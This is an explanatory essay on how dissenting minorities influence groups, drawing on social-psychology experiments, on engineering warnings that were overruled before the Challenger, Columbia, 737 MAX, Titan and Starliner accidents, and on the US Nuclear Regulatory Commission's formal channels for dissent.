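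The two researchers called this "more suggestive than it is firmly established". Sorrentino, King and Leo failed to replicate the result in *The influence of the minority on perception* and suggested that participants' suspicion might explain it. The claim that a minority can change how people see colours is best set aside, but people can still reconsider a view in private without such a change.

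Latane and Wolf (1981), in *The Social Impact of Majorities and Minorities*, rejected the idea of two separate processes. On their account the same rule governs all social influence:

influence = *f*(*S* × *I* × *N*)

Here *S* is the strength of the people exerting influence (their status, for example), *I* is their immediacy, or closeness to the target, and *N* is their number. Minorities get less agreement because *N* is small, and no special kind of thinking is involved.

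The ratio of confederates to participants explains the public answers from 1976 surprisingly well. The majority groups had two confederates for every participant and the minority groups had one for every two, a fourfold difference. The consistent majority also got four times as many green answers as the minority. The match is probably partly luck, and the ratio can't explain why only the minority affected the private colour test.

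### A synthesis of 97 experiments

In 1994 Wendy Wood and four colleagues pooled 97 minority-influence experiments, which tested the two theories much better than any single study could. *Self-Definition, Defensive Processing, and Influence* (Wood, Pool and colleagues, 1996) summarises the results. Compared with people who heard no message, people who heard a minority's case moved towards it by a small to moderate amount when they answered in public, and by about as much when they answered the same question in private. The shift was significantly larger on indirect questions, where people didn't notice that their answer was related to the minority's position. For example, after a minority argued that corporations are mainly responsible for pollution, researchers might ask whether individuals are.

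Privacy alone made no difference, so the common summary that minorities persuade people in private is only half right. People seem to dislike siding with deviants even when nobody is watching, and they lose that reluctance only when they don't realise they are siding with them.

The results fit neither theory fully. Majorities had more influence on direct questions, public and private, as Latane and Wolf would expect, but not on indirect ones. Conversion theory predicts that minorities should have more influence on indirect questions, but they had only as much as majorities.

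The dissenters' identity mattered too. When experimenters described the minority as an unusual social group, such as gay students or a feminist organisation, people agreed with it less on direct questions than on indirect ones. When experimenters described it only with a statistic, such as 18% of the population, the gap disappeared. In a later experiment by Wood and colleagues, people moved away from their own opinion after being told that a group they disliked shared it. An employee whom colleagues see as part of a disliked faction might therefore weaken support for an objection by voicing it.

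### Consistent, but not rigid

Dissenters who repeat themselves can seem stubborn, or seem to have something wrong with them. Charlan Nemeth, an American psychologist, suspected that dissenters persuade when their answers seem to follow something real. In a 1974 experiment that Butera and colleagues describe, Nemeth, Swedlund and Kanki let participants name more than one colour for each slide. Some confederates always said "green". Others said "green" to bright slides and "green-blue" to dim ones, or the reverse. Participants thought the confederates who followed a pattern were more confident and better at judging colour than those who always said "green", and agreed with them more often. Similarly, a manager would probably find it easier to ignore an inspector who fails every weld than one who fails only a particular kind.

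Nemeth also studied a simulated negotiation over accident compensation. According to Save My Exams' *AQA A Level Psychology*, a revision guide, a dissenter who insisted on a low payment had little or no effect, while one who compromised drew concessions from the majority. The guide also reports that Wood's 1994 synthesis found a strong effect of consistency, so a dissenter apparently needs to hold the main point while conceding something.

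Gabriel Mugny's experiments show one way to do that. He gave people texts from environmental, anti-military and xenophobic groups and varied only the slogans. The rigid version was "absolutely" in favour of an extreme position on every theme, while the flexible one was "rather" in favour on some of them. Readers judged both versions equally consistent, but generally agreed more openly with the flexible one. On indirect measures the two usually did equally well. Mugny advised minorities to stay uncompromising towards the people in power and negotiate with everyone else. That advice is awkward inside a firm, where an objector often has to persuade the people in power.

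### From a changed mind to a changed rule

A minority can change people's views on related questions even when they reject its position, which suggests how a rejected objection might have an effect later. Suppose a manager dismisses an engineer's warning about one valve but begins to ask harder questions about similar valves. The manager hasn't agreed to anything but is now more likely to accept the original warning if somebody else raises it. In Prislin's account, Moscovici thought this influence could spread as a few members of the majority privately changed their minds and cautiously told others, until enough of them admitted it publicly to give the group a new norm.

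Each step is plausible, but the experiments tested only the beginning. In the afterimage study, the phase meant to measure influence after the dissenter had left began one minute after the previous phase. Prislin concludes that the field never addressed its original question about social change, partly because studying individuals for an hour is much cheaper than following groups over time. The 97 experiments don't show whether a judge who rejects a dissent is more likely to accept it ten years later.

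Much of the evidence also comes from people who read or heard a minority's view by themselves. Prislin notes that when groups have to talk until they agree, researchers have often found that people openly change their opinions on the question the minority raised. Indirect influence may therefore be typical of people who can hear a minority's view without having to reach agreement.

A majority can also adopt a minority's position and forget who proposed it, which psychologists call *social cryptomnesia*. This would make delayed influence hard to detect, and might explain why courts adopted some old dissents without crediting them. But people can also use it to credit a favourite dissenter without evidence. Prislin warns against romanticising minorities, since the Nazi movement began as one.

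### Sincere dissenters and devil's advocates

If dissent makes people think, a manager might appoint someone to dissent. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment in which Nemeth compared such a devil's advocate with a sincere dissenter. Each participant discussed a compensation case with three other people whose arguments the researchers had written in advance. Two of them agreed with the participant that the payment should be low. In the dissent conditions, the third argued for a high payment, either out of apparent conviction or because the experimenter had openly asked for a devil's advocate. The dissenter's arguments were identical in both cases. Participants then listed their thoughts about the case.

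The devil's advocate mostly prompted people to think of more support for what they already believed. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, followed this up by measuring the number and quality of the solutions people produced. They compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real opinion matched the assigned role, one whose opinion contradicted it, and one whose opinion nobody knew. The sincere dissenter did better than all three, including the advocate who believed the assigned case. In an interview with Behavioral Scientist, *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth explains that you can't properly argue with someone who is pretending.

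Assigned dissent still seems better than none. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, cite two reviews in which devil's advocacy and similar techniques improved group decisions. They add that the benefit might come more from the structure these techniques impose on a meeting than from the disagreement itself.

### Can a wrong dissenter improve a decision?

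In the review *Minority Influence Theory*, Nemeth argues that dissent leads people to search for more information and, on balance, to make better decisions, even when the dissenter is wrong. That would be a strong reason for firms to tolerate objections, but it is hard to test properly, because a group with varied opinions is also more likely to include someone who is right, and that person may account for all of the improvement.

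To separate the two, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues asked groups of three students to choose one of four candidates for a job as an airline pilot. Candidate C was the best, with seven good points and three bad ones, while A, B and D each had four good points and six bad ones. But each student saw only part of this information: four good points and two bad ones for each of A, B and D, and three of each for C. Researchers call this a *hidden profile*, because a group can identify the best choice only by combining what its members separately know.

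The students studied their sheets and chose a favourite, and the researchers then sorted them into groups, so all the disagreement was real:

- When all three preferred the same wrong candidate, 2 of 28 groups (7%) ended up choosing C.
- When they disagreed but all preferred wrong candidates, 12 of 46 groups (26%) chose C.
- When they disagreed and one of them preferred C, 26 of 42 groups (62%) did.

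All 19 groups whose members had complete information from the start chose C, so the task wasn't hard in itself. The groups that agreed at the outset ended their discussions too early. They talked for 15 minutes on average and mentioned 54% of the available facts, compared with 26 minutes and 71% in the groups with dissent. One group that agreed from the start mentioned no facts.

The benefit of a wrong dissenter is less certain than the rise from 7% to 26% suggests. The difference only just reached statistical significance (*p* = 0.044), and a rough calculation from the group counts puts the true gain between 3 and 35 percentage points. Earlier studies found little or no benefit. When Stasser and Titus introduced this kind of task in 1985, groups with conflicting preferences found the best option 12% of the time, and groups that agreed found it 24% of the time. In a 2002 study by Brodbeck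 and colleagues, the rate was 5% when one member of three disagreed and zero when nobody did. In the 2006 experiment, about three-quarters of the groups whose dissenters were wrong still missed the best option, and having a member who already preferred the right answer helped much more.

A dissenter can also help by breaking a consensus that shapes how people understand the question. Wood and colleagues describe a 1980 experiment by Allen and Wilder in which participants learned that everyone in a group had agreed they would never go out of their way to help someone if it meant giving up some pleasure. Participants decided that "go out of my way" must mean risking one's life, which made the group's answer seem reasonable. When one person in the group shared the participant's own view instead, participants took that person to mean the phrase in its ordinary sense, and they could keep that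 reading themselves.

### Do groups forgive a dissenter who was right?

Chan, Louis and Jetten (2010), in *When groups are wrong and deviants are right*, tested what happens when a group has wrongly punished one of its members. Participants, 73 in one experiment and 94 in the other, read about a member of their own group who had rightly argued for change but been treated as a deviant. The member's argument was moral in the first experiment and scientific in the second. The researchers varied whether the group changed its opinion and whether it took the member back.

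Participants felt most negative about the dissenter when the group had neither adopted the dissenter's view nor reinstated them. Either step eased the hostility. Participants seem to have followed the group's official treatment of the dissenter, so being right wasn't enough to restore a reputation. But the dissenter was right in every version, so the experiments can't show how much vindication helped. Participants were also judging a stranger in a story. Real colleagues may have joined in the punishment, and might find it harder to be generous.

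### Waiting for the leaders to go

The physicist Max Planck remarked that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019), whose title alludes to this remark, examines what happened to the subfields of 452 eminent life scientists who died prematurely. Because an early death comes at a more or less arbitrary moment in a field's development, this is better evidence about turnover than a study of retirements, or of the court appointments that often precede an overruling.

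Azoulay and colleagues report that after a leading scientist died, the scientist's collaborators published less in the field, while articles by everyone else rose by 8.6% on average. These articles were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. Many came from people who hadn't worked in the field before and who drew on different earlier research. These newcomers had apparently been reluctant to challenge the leader while he or she was alive. Even afterwards, they mostly entered subfields where the surviving scientists were not too hostile to outside ideas.

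This supports a weaker version of Planck's remark. Removing one powerful person lets in work that was otherwise kept out, but the effect, 8.6%, is modest. The study counts articles and citations. It doesn't show that anyone changed their mind, and it can't show whether the newcomers revived ideas the leader had rejected or brought new ones.

### How much carries over to organisations?

The ratings below are for what the studies themselves support, before any allowance for the difference between a laboratory and a workplace.

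| Condition that helps a minority view | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Its holders don't waver | Strong | Open agreement stays low |
| Somebody in the group already prefers the right answer | Fairly strong | The researchers couldn't fully randomise who did |
| People don't see its holders as social deviants | Moderate | Mostly brief contact with strangers |
| The dissent is sincere | Moderate | Few studies, largely from Nemeth's group |
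| Its holders follow the evidence or give way on lesser points | Moderate | Little or no extra indirect influence |
| Others disagree too, even wrongly | Weak to moderate | Inconsistent results |
| The group reinstates the dissenter or changes its position | Weak | Two small experiments |
| A dominant leader departs | Strong for new entrants to science | Doesn't track rejected views |
| Time passes | Almost none | Hardly anyone has followed groups for long |

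Most participants in the laboratory studies were students, who risked perhaps a moment's embarrassment by disagreeing. In a firm, a colleague who agrees with an objector may lose a promotion by admitting it, so the gap between what people think and what they say is probably wider than in the laboratory. Many employees will never voice the objection at all. The confederates in Moscovici's experiments could be perfectly consistent because that was their job, whereas an employee who keeps objecting for months is taking a real risk. Moscovici thought minorities gain influence by visibly making sacrifices for their position, so that risk could also make the objection more credible.

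Some differences between experiments and workplaces favour real dissenters. Experimenters usually give the minority no special expertise, while an engineer who objects to a design may know more about it than anyone else. Employees may also have weeks, rather than minutes, to return with new data or find an ally.

The findings on group decisions are the hardest to apply to safety decisions. The students in Schulz-Hardt's study knew that a correct answer existed, all wanted to find it, and had to agree unanimously before they could leave. A single dissenter could therefore keep the discussion going, whereas a manager with a deadline can end the meeting and go ahead despite an objection.

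## What changed after engineers' warnings were overruled and accidents followed?

Before the losses of two space shuttles, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners and the submersible Titan, managers under schedule pressure went ahead despite warnings from their own staff or contractors. The rules changed afterwards, mainly because people had died. After an accident, outside investigators usually take over the safety question. The earlier warnings shaped the reforms more than they prompted them, by helping investigators find the cause or proving that managers had known about the danger.

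These disputes are much better documented than most workplace disagreements because inquiries had the power to question witnesses. All four cases ended in deaths, so NASA's 2024 test of Boeing's Starliner capsule, which nearly went wrong but killed nobody, is a useful check.

| Case | Earliest well-dated objection | What happened | Main report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger | Memo, July 1985 | Broke up after launch, January 1986 | June 1986 |
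| Columbia | Requests for images, January 2003 | Broke up on re-entry, February 2003 | August 2003 |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Query about a sensor, December 2015 | Crashes, October 2018 and March 2019 | September 2020 |
| Titan | Inspection report, January 2018 | Imploded, June 2023 | August 2025 |
| Starliner | Disputes over the crew's return, mid-2024 | Thrusters failed, June 2024; no injuries | February 2026 |

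### A warning about Challenger's seals

Each of the space shuttle's two booster rockets was a stack of segments, and two rubber O-rings in every joint kept the burning gas inside. The first ring was supposed to seal within a fraction of a second of ignition, and the second was a backup. In June 1985 engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, examined a joint that had flown in April. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, recalls in the Online Ethics Center's *Early Evidence of a Temperature Effect* that gas had burned up to 0.171 inches into the first ring and had also damaged the second. The engineers suspected that the first ring had never sealed during the two-minute burn.

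In *Memo from R. M. Boisjoly to R. K. Lund*, Boisjoly (1985) warned Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president of engineering, on 31 July that a seal failure could be disastrous. The memo had some effect. An attempt to form a team to work on the seals had virtually failed on 19 July, but after the memo the company formally created one, which first met on 15 August. However, Boisjoly's boss stamped the memo "company private", according to Boisjoly's account for the Online Ethics Center, and few people saw it until Boisjoly read it to investigators the following February.

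Since 1982, NASA itself had listed the seals as a part with no back-up whose failure could destroy the shuttle. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) found that NASA had restricted launches in July 1985 because of the seal damage. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, imposed the restriction and then waived it for six flights in a row. The senior officials who approved launches did not know about the restriction or the waivers.

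### The night before the launch

On 27 January 1986 forecasters predicted about 26°F (−3°C) for the next morning's launch. The seals had never been colder than 53°F (12°C) at an earlier launch. That evening Thiokol's engineers in Utah explained their worries by telephone to NASA staff in Alabama and Florida, and Lund recommended waiting until the seals reached 53°F. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled but wouldn't launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy disputed the engineers' reading of the data. Joseph Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programme, at first backed his engineers, then asked for five minutes off the line.

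The break lasted about half an hour. Jerald Mason, the most senior Thiokol manager in the room, said they had to make a management decision. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson kept objecting. Thompson sketched the joint on a pad, and Boisjoly brought out photographs of soot that had leaked past the seals on an earlier cold flight. Both gave up when they saw they were getting nowhere. Mason asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and four managers then agreed to recommend launching.

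Kilminster went back on the line and read out the new recommendation. When a NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, nobody answered. Hardy's earlier remark meant that Thiokol had a veto, but only its managers could use it, not its engineers.

Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, kept arguing for a delay after the call, and the managers there told him it wasn't his concern. Mulloy considered the matter settled at his level. The launch director and three other senior officials later testified that nobody had told them about Thiokol's objections. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people aboard.

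### How strong was the case against launching?

The engineers' case looked weaker that night than it does in hindsight. Boisjoly's argument was about timing. As pressure builds at ignition, the joint flexes and the gap around the seal widens. If the first ring moves into place too slowly, gas can get past it when the second ring has also lost contact. Cold stiffens the rubber, and Boisjoly compared sealing the gap with a cold ring to shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. He was fairly comfortable with a ring that sealed in the first 170 milliseconds, but feared that the cold would delay sealing into the next 160.

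The worst leak so far had been on the coldest flight, at 53°F, and had left black soot between the rings. But soot had also leaked on a flight at 75°F (24°C). Asked to quantify the risk, Boisjoly said he couldn't, and that he had been trying since October to get data on how well cold rubber springs back. Mulloy could cite two tests at 30°F in which a ring had sealed in time, although in a test rig rather than a real joint. NASA officials said the engineers' data "didn't hold together", according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*. Even McDonald told the Rogers Commission that the data were "not totally conclusive", though some of them suggested greater risk.

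In fact, a better argument was available. The discussion had concentrated on flights with damaged seals, and among those flights temperature seemed to matter little. The Commission later added the flights with no damage. Seals had suffered heat damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, and on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage is

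C(7,4) / C(24,4) = 35 / 10,626 ≈ 0.003

or about one in 300. Nearly all the information needed for this comparison existed before the launch, but nobody put it on a chart.

Even that chart would only have shown that cold made damage more likely. On every earlier flight the joints had held in the end, and no shuttle had flown at close to 26°F. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that nobody could have proved that all the seals would fail, because they held in five of Challenger's six joints of this kind.

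Whether the evidence was good enough depends on whether the contractor had to prove that the motor was ready to fly or that it would fail. NASA normally required contractors to show they were ready. Lund testified that this time he found himself trying to prove to Marshall that the motor wouldn't work, and couldn't. Under the normal rule, a suspicious pattern and no flight experience below 53°F were ample grounds for waiting for a warmer day.

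### Pressure or gradual acceptance?

The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their position at Marshall's urging, and against their engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, a consultancy's review of the case, mentions an unproven theory that NASA was under political pressure to launch before the President's State of the Union address that day. Others thought Thiokol's managers were worried about their bid for a new booster contract.

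The sociologist Diane Vaughan offered a different explanation in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She went through years of NASA's paperwork and found that the people involved had mostly followed the rules. Each time a seal came back damaged, engineers and managers analysed it, decided the damage was within a safe margin, and recorded this as a reason to keep flying. They then judged the next case, which might be slightly worse, against that record. Vaughan called this the *normalisation of deviance*, meaning that people in an organisation gradually come to accept something their original standards would have ruled out. In her account, the engineers took part in this too, and the launch could go ahead without anyone being callous or dishonest.

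Much of the Commission's own evidence supports her. NASA's booster managers didn't class seal erosion as an anomaly, so nobody logged it for their superiors to review. In its chapter on the history of the joint, the Rogers Commission wrote that managers first failed to recognise the problem, then failed to fix it, and "finally treated it as an acceptable flight risk". Boisjoly's main chart that night even included what he called his "comfort basis" for continuing to fly in normal conditions.

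Vaughan's account of gradual acceptance probably explains why NASA was still flying this joint in January 1986, but it is a poor explanation for why Thiokol withdrew its advice during the half-hour break. Pressure from a customer explains that decision. The forecast was far outside the range that the engineers had learned to accept, and by Boisjoly's account none of them spoke in favour of launching. Mulloy admitted he may have said that the new temperature limit could ground the shuttle until April. Mason denied that such remarks had much effect on him, whereas Lund said he had never had that kind of reaction from Marshall before.

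### What the Commission took from the dissenters

In June 1986 the Commission told NASA to redesign the joint under independent supervision. It also called for a safety office at headquarters that would report directly to the head of NASA, and for a policy on who could impose and lift launch restrictions. The shuttle didn't fly again until September 1988.

NASA would have redesigned the joint without Boisjoly's help. The Los Angeles Times reported that by the end of February 1986, photographs of the launch already supported the theory that a seal had failed.

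The dissenters contributed much more to the changes in management. The readiness papers for the flight were several inches thick and didn't mention the seals. McDonald alerted the Commission to the teleconference, according to the Online Ethics Center, and Boisjoly read his memo to the commissioners. Without McDonald and Boisjoly, investigators might have found only a faulty part and optimistic paperwork, and concluded that NASA had made an honest technical mistake.

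They would probably have learned something, because within two weeks of the accident The New York Times had quoted another warning, a July 1985 memo in which Richard Cook, a NASA budget analyst, wrote that possible seal failure was compromising flight safety. The Los Angeles Times (1986) noted that this fitted badly with the milder account Cook's superior was giving. But nobody could have learned about the reversal on the last night from Cook's memo. The dissenters' evidence on that point passes all three tests of influence.

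### Columbia, seventeen years later

NASA made a very similar mistake in January 2003. About 82 seconds after the shuttle Columbia took off, a piece of insulating foam came off its fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers who saw the launch film asked through three routes for military satellites or telescopes to photograph the wing in orbit. Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, stopped the request after she could not find anyone who would state a formal requirement for the images. Rodney Rocha, who had pressed hardest for them, drafted an email calling the decision almost irresponsible but never sent it to her. On 1 February, hot gas entered the damaged wing during re-entry, and all seven astronauts died.

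Foam had come off on many earlier flights without doing serious harm, so NASA had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. Its engineers again had to prove that there was a danger, this time without photographs that might have shown it. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which took advice from Vaughan, concluded that NASA had never fixed the organisational causes of the Challenger accident. NASA had the safety office that the Rogers Commission had asked for, but safety staff at its centres depended on funding from the programmes they were supposed to check.

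The board recommended that NASA routinely arrange to photograph every shuttle in orbit, as the engineers had wanted for this one. It also called for an independent technical authority outside the shuttle programme that would set the engineering requirements and have sole power to waive them. Under that arrangement, Mulloy couldn't have waived his own restriction six times.

The board could identify the physical cause without the engineers' emails, because it had film of the foam strike and its investigators had knocked a large hole in a wing panel by firing foam at it. The emails proved that NASA had turned down a chance to discover the damage while the crew was still alive, which made it very hard to describe the accident as bad luck.

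NASA went on to create a technical authority and a formal procedure for dissenting opinions. More than twenty years later, the outside panel that advises NASA on safety still counts technical authority among the agency's biggest challenges, according to NASA's summary of the panel's report for 2025.

### Boeing's 737 MAX

The 737 MAX's MCAS software pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor showed it pitching up too steeply. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. In December 2015 a Boeing engineer asked colleagues whether a single sensor failure could mislead it. This was more a question than an objection, and Boeing kept the design. Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

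Whistleblowers gave records to congressional investigators. The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes the investigators' eighteen-month inquiry. Internal messages the investigators published showed that Boeing had dismissed employees' concerns about the single sensor, according to AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters*.

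Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020) reported that the investigators also found that managers at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft, had overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's urging. The best-known of those disputes were about other hazards, such as whether debris from a broken engine could cut the MAX's rudder cables. The FAA's experts hadn't predicted these crashes, but their objections showed that the agency had given way to the company it was regulating.

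In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. For years the FAA had let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on its behalf. The Act requires the FAA to approve those employees individually, forbids their supervisors to interfere with that work, and extends whistleblower protection to the staff of aircraft manufacturers. The committee that investigated Boeing also produced the House's bill, so the bill's drafters knew about the objections.

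It's harder to show that the objections made the law more likely. The flight recorders showed what the sensor and MCAS had done, and regulators grounded the aircraft until Boeing changed the software. Two crashes of a new model in less than five months would very likely have led to some reform of certification anyway. The House Transportation Committee also argued for reform on grounds that didn't depend on the dissenters. Boeing and the FAA had both suggested that the MAX complied with the regulations, so the committee concluded that something must be wrong with the regulations. The dissenters probably made the most difference to the clauses on interference and whistleblowing, which protect people in their position.

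### OceanGate and the complaint nobody followed up

David Lochridge was director of marine operations at OceanGate, which was building a carbon-fibre submersible, the Titan, to take paying passengers to the wreck of the Titanic. In January 2018 he wrote a highly critical inspection report on its hull. He had already asked several times to see documents on the hull's structural strength, and worried that OceanGate was avoiding independent certification. Aerossurance's *OceanGate Titan*, which quotes from the US Coast Guard's investigation, describes Lochridge's two-hour meeting afterwards with the chief executive, Stockton Rush. Rush agreed that OceanGate had hired Lochridge for his careful approach to safety, but said this was now "fundamentally opposite" to the approach he wanted. OceanGate fired Lochridge soon afterwards and gave him ten minutes to clear his desk.

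In February Lochridge complained to the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) that OceanGate had dismissed him for raising safety concerns. CBS News reported that OceanGate responded by suing him for breach of confidentiality. He eventually withdrew the complaint because of the stress of the litigation, according to USAfrica's *Coast Guard OceanGate evaded oversight before Titan tragedy* (2025).

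OceanGate treated later objectors no better. In July 2022 passengers heard a loud bang as the Titan came up from a dive. A contractor passed on their concerns, and a director told her she lacked an "explorer mindset". OceanGate sent her home before her contract ended. On 18 June 2023 the Titan imploded on its way down to the Titanic, killing Rush and four others.

Lochridge was right about the danger, although he had never inspected the hull that failed. OceanGate found damage in the first hull in 2019 and built a second one. The second hull made only eleven test dives, none deeper than 170 metres, before OceanGate sent people down in it to 3,840 metres. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Marine transportation safety investigation report M23A0169* (2026) found that OceanGate had never checked whether the finished carbon fibre was as strong as the design assumed. Damage probably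 built up with each dive until the cylinder gave way. Lochridge's main complaint, that OceanGate was relying on a hull without properly testing it, applied equally to both hulls.

The Coast Guard's August 2025 report called the loss of the Titan preventable and made 17 safety recommendations, according to Professional Mariner's *Titan report calls for stronger oversight of submersibles*. Michigan Public (2025) noted that the report's account of a company that silenced critics closely matches what Lochridge and other former staff had said at a public hearing. OceanGate had recorded the January 2018 meeting, apparently to justify getting rid of Lochridge. The U.S. Coast Guard's list of exhibits includes the transcript and OSHA's file on his complaint.

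Lochridge had given up on his complaint to OSHA years before the investigation, but it still led to one of the reforms. The Coast Guard found that OSHA hadn't followed up the complaint properly, and that if it had, OceanGate might have complied with the regulations or dropped its Titanic trips. The two agencies have since improved their communications, according to The Maritime Executive's *USCG report on Titan cites glaring failures calling incident preventable*.

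He had less influence on the Coast Guard's call for wider regulation of submersibles, because others had already asked for much the same thing. The Marine Technology Society, an industry body, warned Rush in March 2018 that his approach could end in catastrophe. The International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, had issued guidelines for passenger submersibles in 2001. Canada turned them into a policy in 2005 and added reporting requirements in April 2026, but it can't enforce either. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada wants the government to make the guidelines compulsory. The five deaths renewed attention to regulation, but three years later Canada still had no binding rule that would have stopped the Titan.

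### Starliner, where the cautious side won

In June 2024 NASA sent two astronauts, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, to the International Space Station on the first crewed flight of Boeing's Starliner capsule. Five thrusters failed on the approach, and for a while the capsule couldn't move forward. Four recovered, and the capsule docked. NASA and Boeing then spent the summer arguing about whether to bring the astronauts home in it. NASA sent Starliner back empty in September, and the pair came home on a SpaceX capsule the following March.

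The people who didn't trust Starliner got their way on the most important question, whether the astronauts should return on it. Another thruster failed during the empty capsule's return, leaving only one to do its job. Losing that one too would have killed a crew, according to The Space Review's *We failed them*. Starliner landed safely. The flight showed that the danger was real, but it didn't settle whether the astronauts would have survived the trip.

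Yet the inquiry report NASA released in February 2026 reads in places like a report on Challenger. Some of the 66 people interviewed thought NASA had to show that Boeing's capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show that it was safe. One compared arguing against the prevailing view to "pushing a rock uphill". People shouted in meetings. Roulette of Reuters reported that an official complained there was no clear way to resolve conflicts between the teams. Some managers held back from challenging Boeing because they feared it would abandon the programme.

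Starliner also had a familiar history of accepted risk. Thrusters had failed on both of its earlier, uncrewed flights, and tests before the first flight had shown that they might get hotter than their approved limits. NASA agreed to fly a crew without resolving this. Aerospace America reports that NASA wanted two companies able to carry astronauts, and that this sometimes overrode technical concerns. The schedule added to the problem. For 41 months of the five years before the crewed flight, the team believed it was within six months of a launch.

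All this was hard to see from outside, since a sensible final decision can evidently make an organisation look better at handling disagreement than it is. The panel that advises NASA on safety commended the agency's handling of the mission in its report for 2024, according to Tribou in *Watchdog panel’s annual NASA safety report reveals new Boeing Starliner issue*. The panel later changed its emphasis, as *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously* reports. It said NASA should have declared a mishap or a close call soon after docking, which would have put the safety office in charge of the investigation. Instead, the programme at first investigated itself.

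The published report doesn't name the people it quotes, so outsiders can't match particular objections with dates, which makes the first test of influence hard to apply. The evidence is good on the second test, because the findings about management are based on those interviews. NASA now classes the flight as its most serious kind of mishap, and says it won't put another crew on Starliner until it understands the failures and has fully qualified the propulsion system. The report made 61 recommendations. In June 2026 NASA and Boeing were still working through the problems it raised, and the next flight, without a crew, might be as much as a year away, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA Boeing committed to Starliner 1 launch despite unclear timeline* (2026). It's too early to tell whether an engineer who objected today would have an easier time.

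Nobody had died, and NASA took the report fully seriously only under new leadership. Jared Isaacman, the agency's new head, told staff in a letter quoted by NASASpaceflight (2026) that NASA's costs had reached a hundred times the threshold for a serious mishap, but that concern for the programme's reputation had helped to stop anyone declaring one. Isaacman had flown twice with SpaceX as a paying customer and had long criticised contractors like Boeing, so he had little reason to protect the old decisions. But the investigators finished their report in November 2025, before he took over, so his views alone can't explain their findings.

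## Do official channels for dissent change decisions?

Official channels for dissent seldom reverse a decision that managers have already made. They are better at getting a written objection to a senior official who has to answer it, which Morton Thiokol's engineers had no way to do on the night before Challenger's launch. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects civilian reactors, is the most useful case to study because it runs two such channels, one for draft decisions and one for final ones, and publishes a good deal about them.

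### Objecting before anyone signs

The NRC's (2020) directive on the *non-concurrence process* lets employees object to a document that is still circulating for approval. They must have written it, contributed to it or been assigned to review it, and contractors can't take part. Employees normally have to try to resolve the disagreement by talking first. If that fails, they fill in a form with their reasons and a proposed alternative, and their supervisor adds comments.

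A senior manager, usually the one directly above the person who will sign the document, then takes charge. A coordinator and the employee agree on a summary of the objection. The coordinator consults the other people involved and writes an evaluation if the employee asked for one. The senior manager can ask for changes to the document before approving the evaluation.

The signer normally has to wait until the process is finished, so the employee can delay the decision for a while. A signer who can't wait has to go through the director of the Office of Enforcement, which runs the programme. Managers aren't supposed to blame the employee for the delay.

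The employee may end up agreeing, accept some changes but still object, object as strongly as before, or drop the matter. Sometimes managers withdraw the document. On one published form about a planned new type of reactor, NRC's *Non-Concurrence Process*, someone ticked both "concurred" and "continued to non-concur", apparently because one objector was satisfied and another wasn't.

When an employee who objected ends up agreeing, the final document doesn't mention the objection, although the NRC keeps the form. A count based on final documents would therefore miss the most successful objections. The public sees a form only if the employee asks for its release and managers approve, or if someone obtains it under the Freedom of Information Act.

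### Challenging a settled position

Non-concurrence has no appeal stage, but an employee who loses can challenge the document again once the agency has issued it, by filing a *Differing Professional Opinion* (DPO). The NRC (2023) laid down these steps, which applied until a revision in 2026:

1. An employee or contractor files a form that identifies the disputed position and explains what could happen if the agency keeps it. The NRC doesn't accept anonymous DPOs, but a manager can file one for somebody who wants to stay unnamed.
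2. The programme's manager checks that the filing is eligible and may try to broker a quick settlement.
3. A panel, normally of three NRC experts, examines the issue. One member comes from the filer's own list of suggestions, if there is one. The chair normally works in a different office, and as far as possible nobody on the panel should have helped to form the disputed position. The panel has to ignore the filer's qualifications and motives.
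4. The panel reports to the decision-maker, usually the head of the office that issued the document. Its recommendations aren't binding.
5. The decision-maker sends the filer a written decision with reasons.
6. An employee, but not a contractor, can appeal within 15 business days. Most appeals go to the Executive Director for Operations, who is in charge of the agency's staff.

The NRC aimed to finish the first five steps in 135 business days and an appeal in another 77, about ten months in total. It keeps the files for 30 years and, as with non-concurrence, releases them if the filer asks and managers agree.

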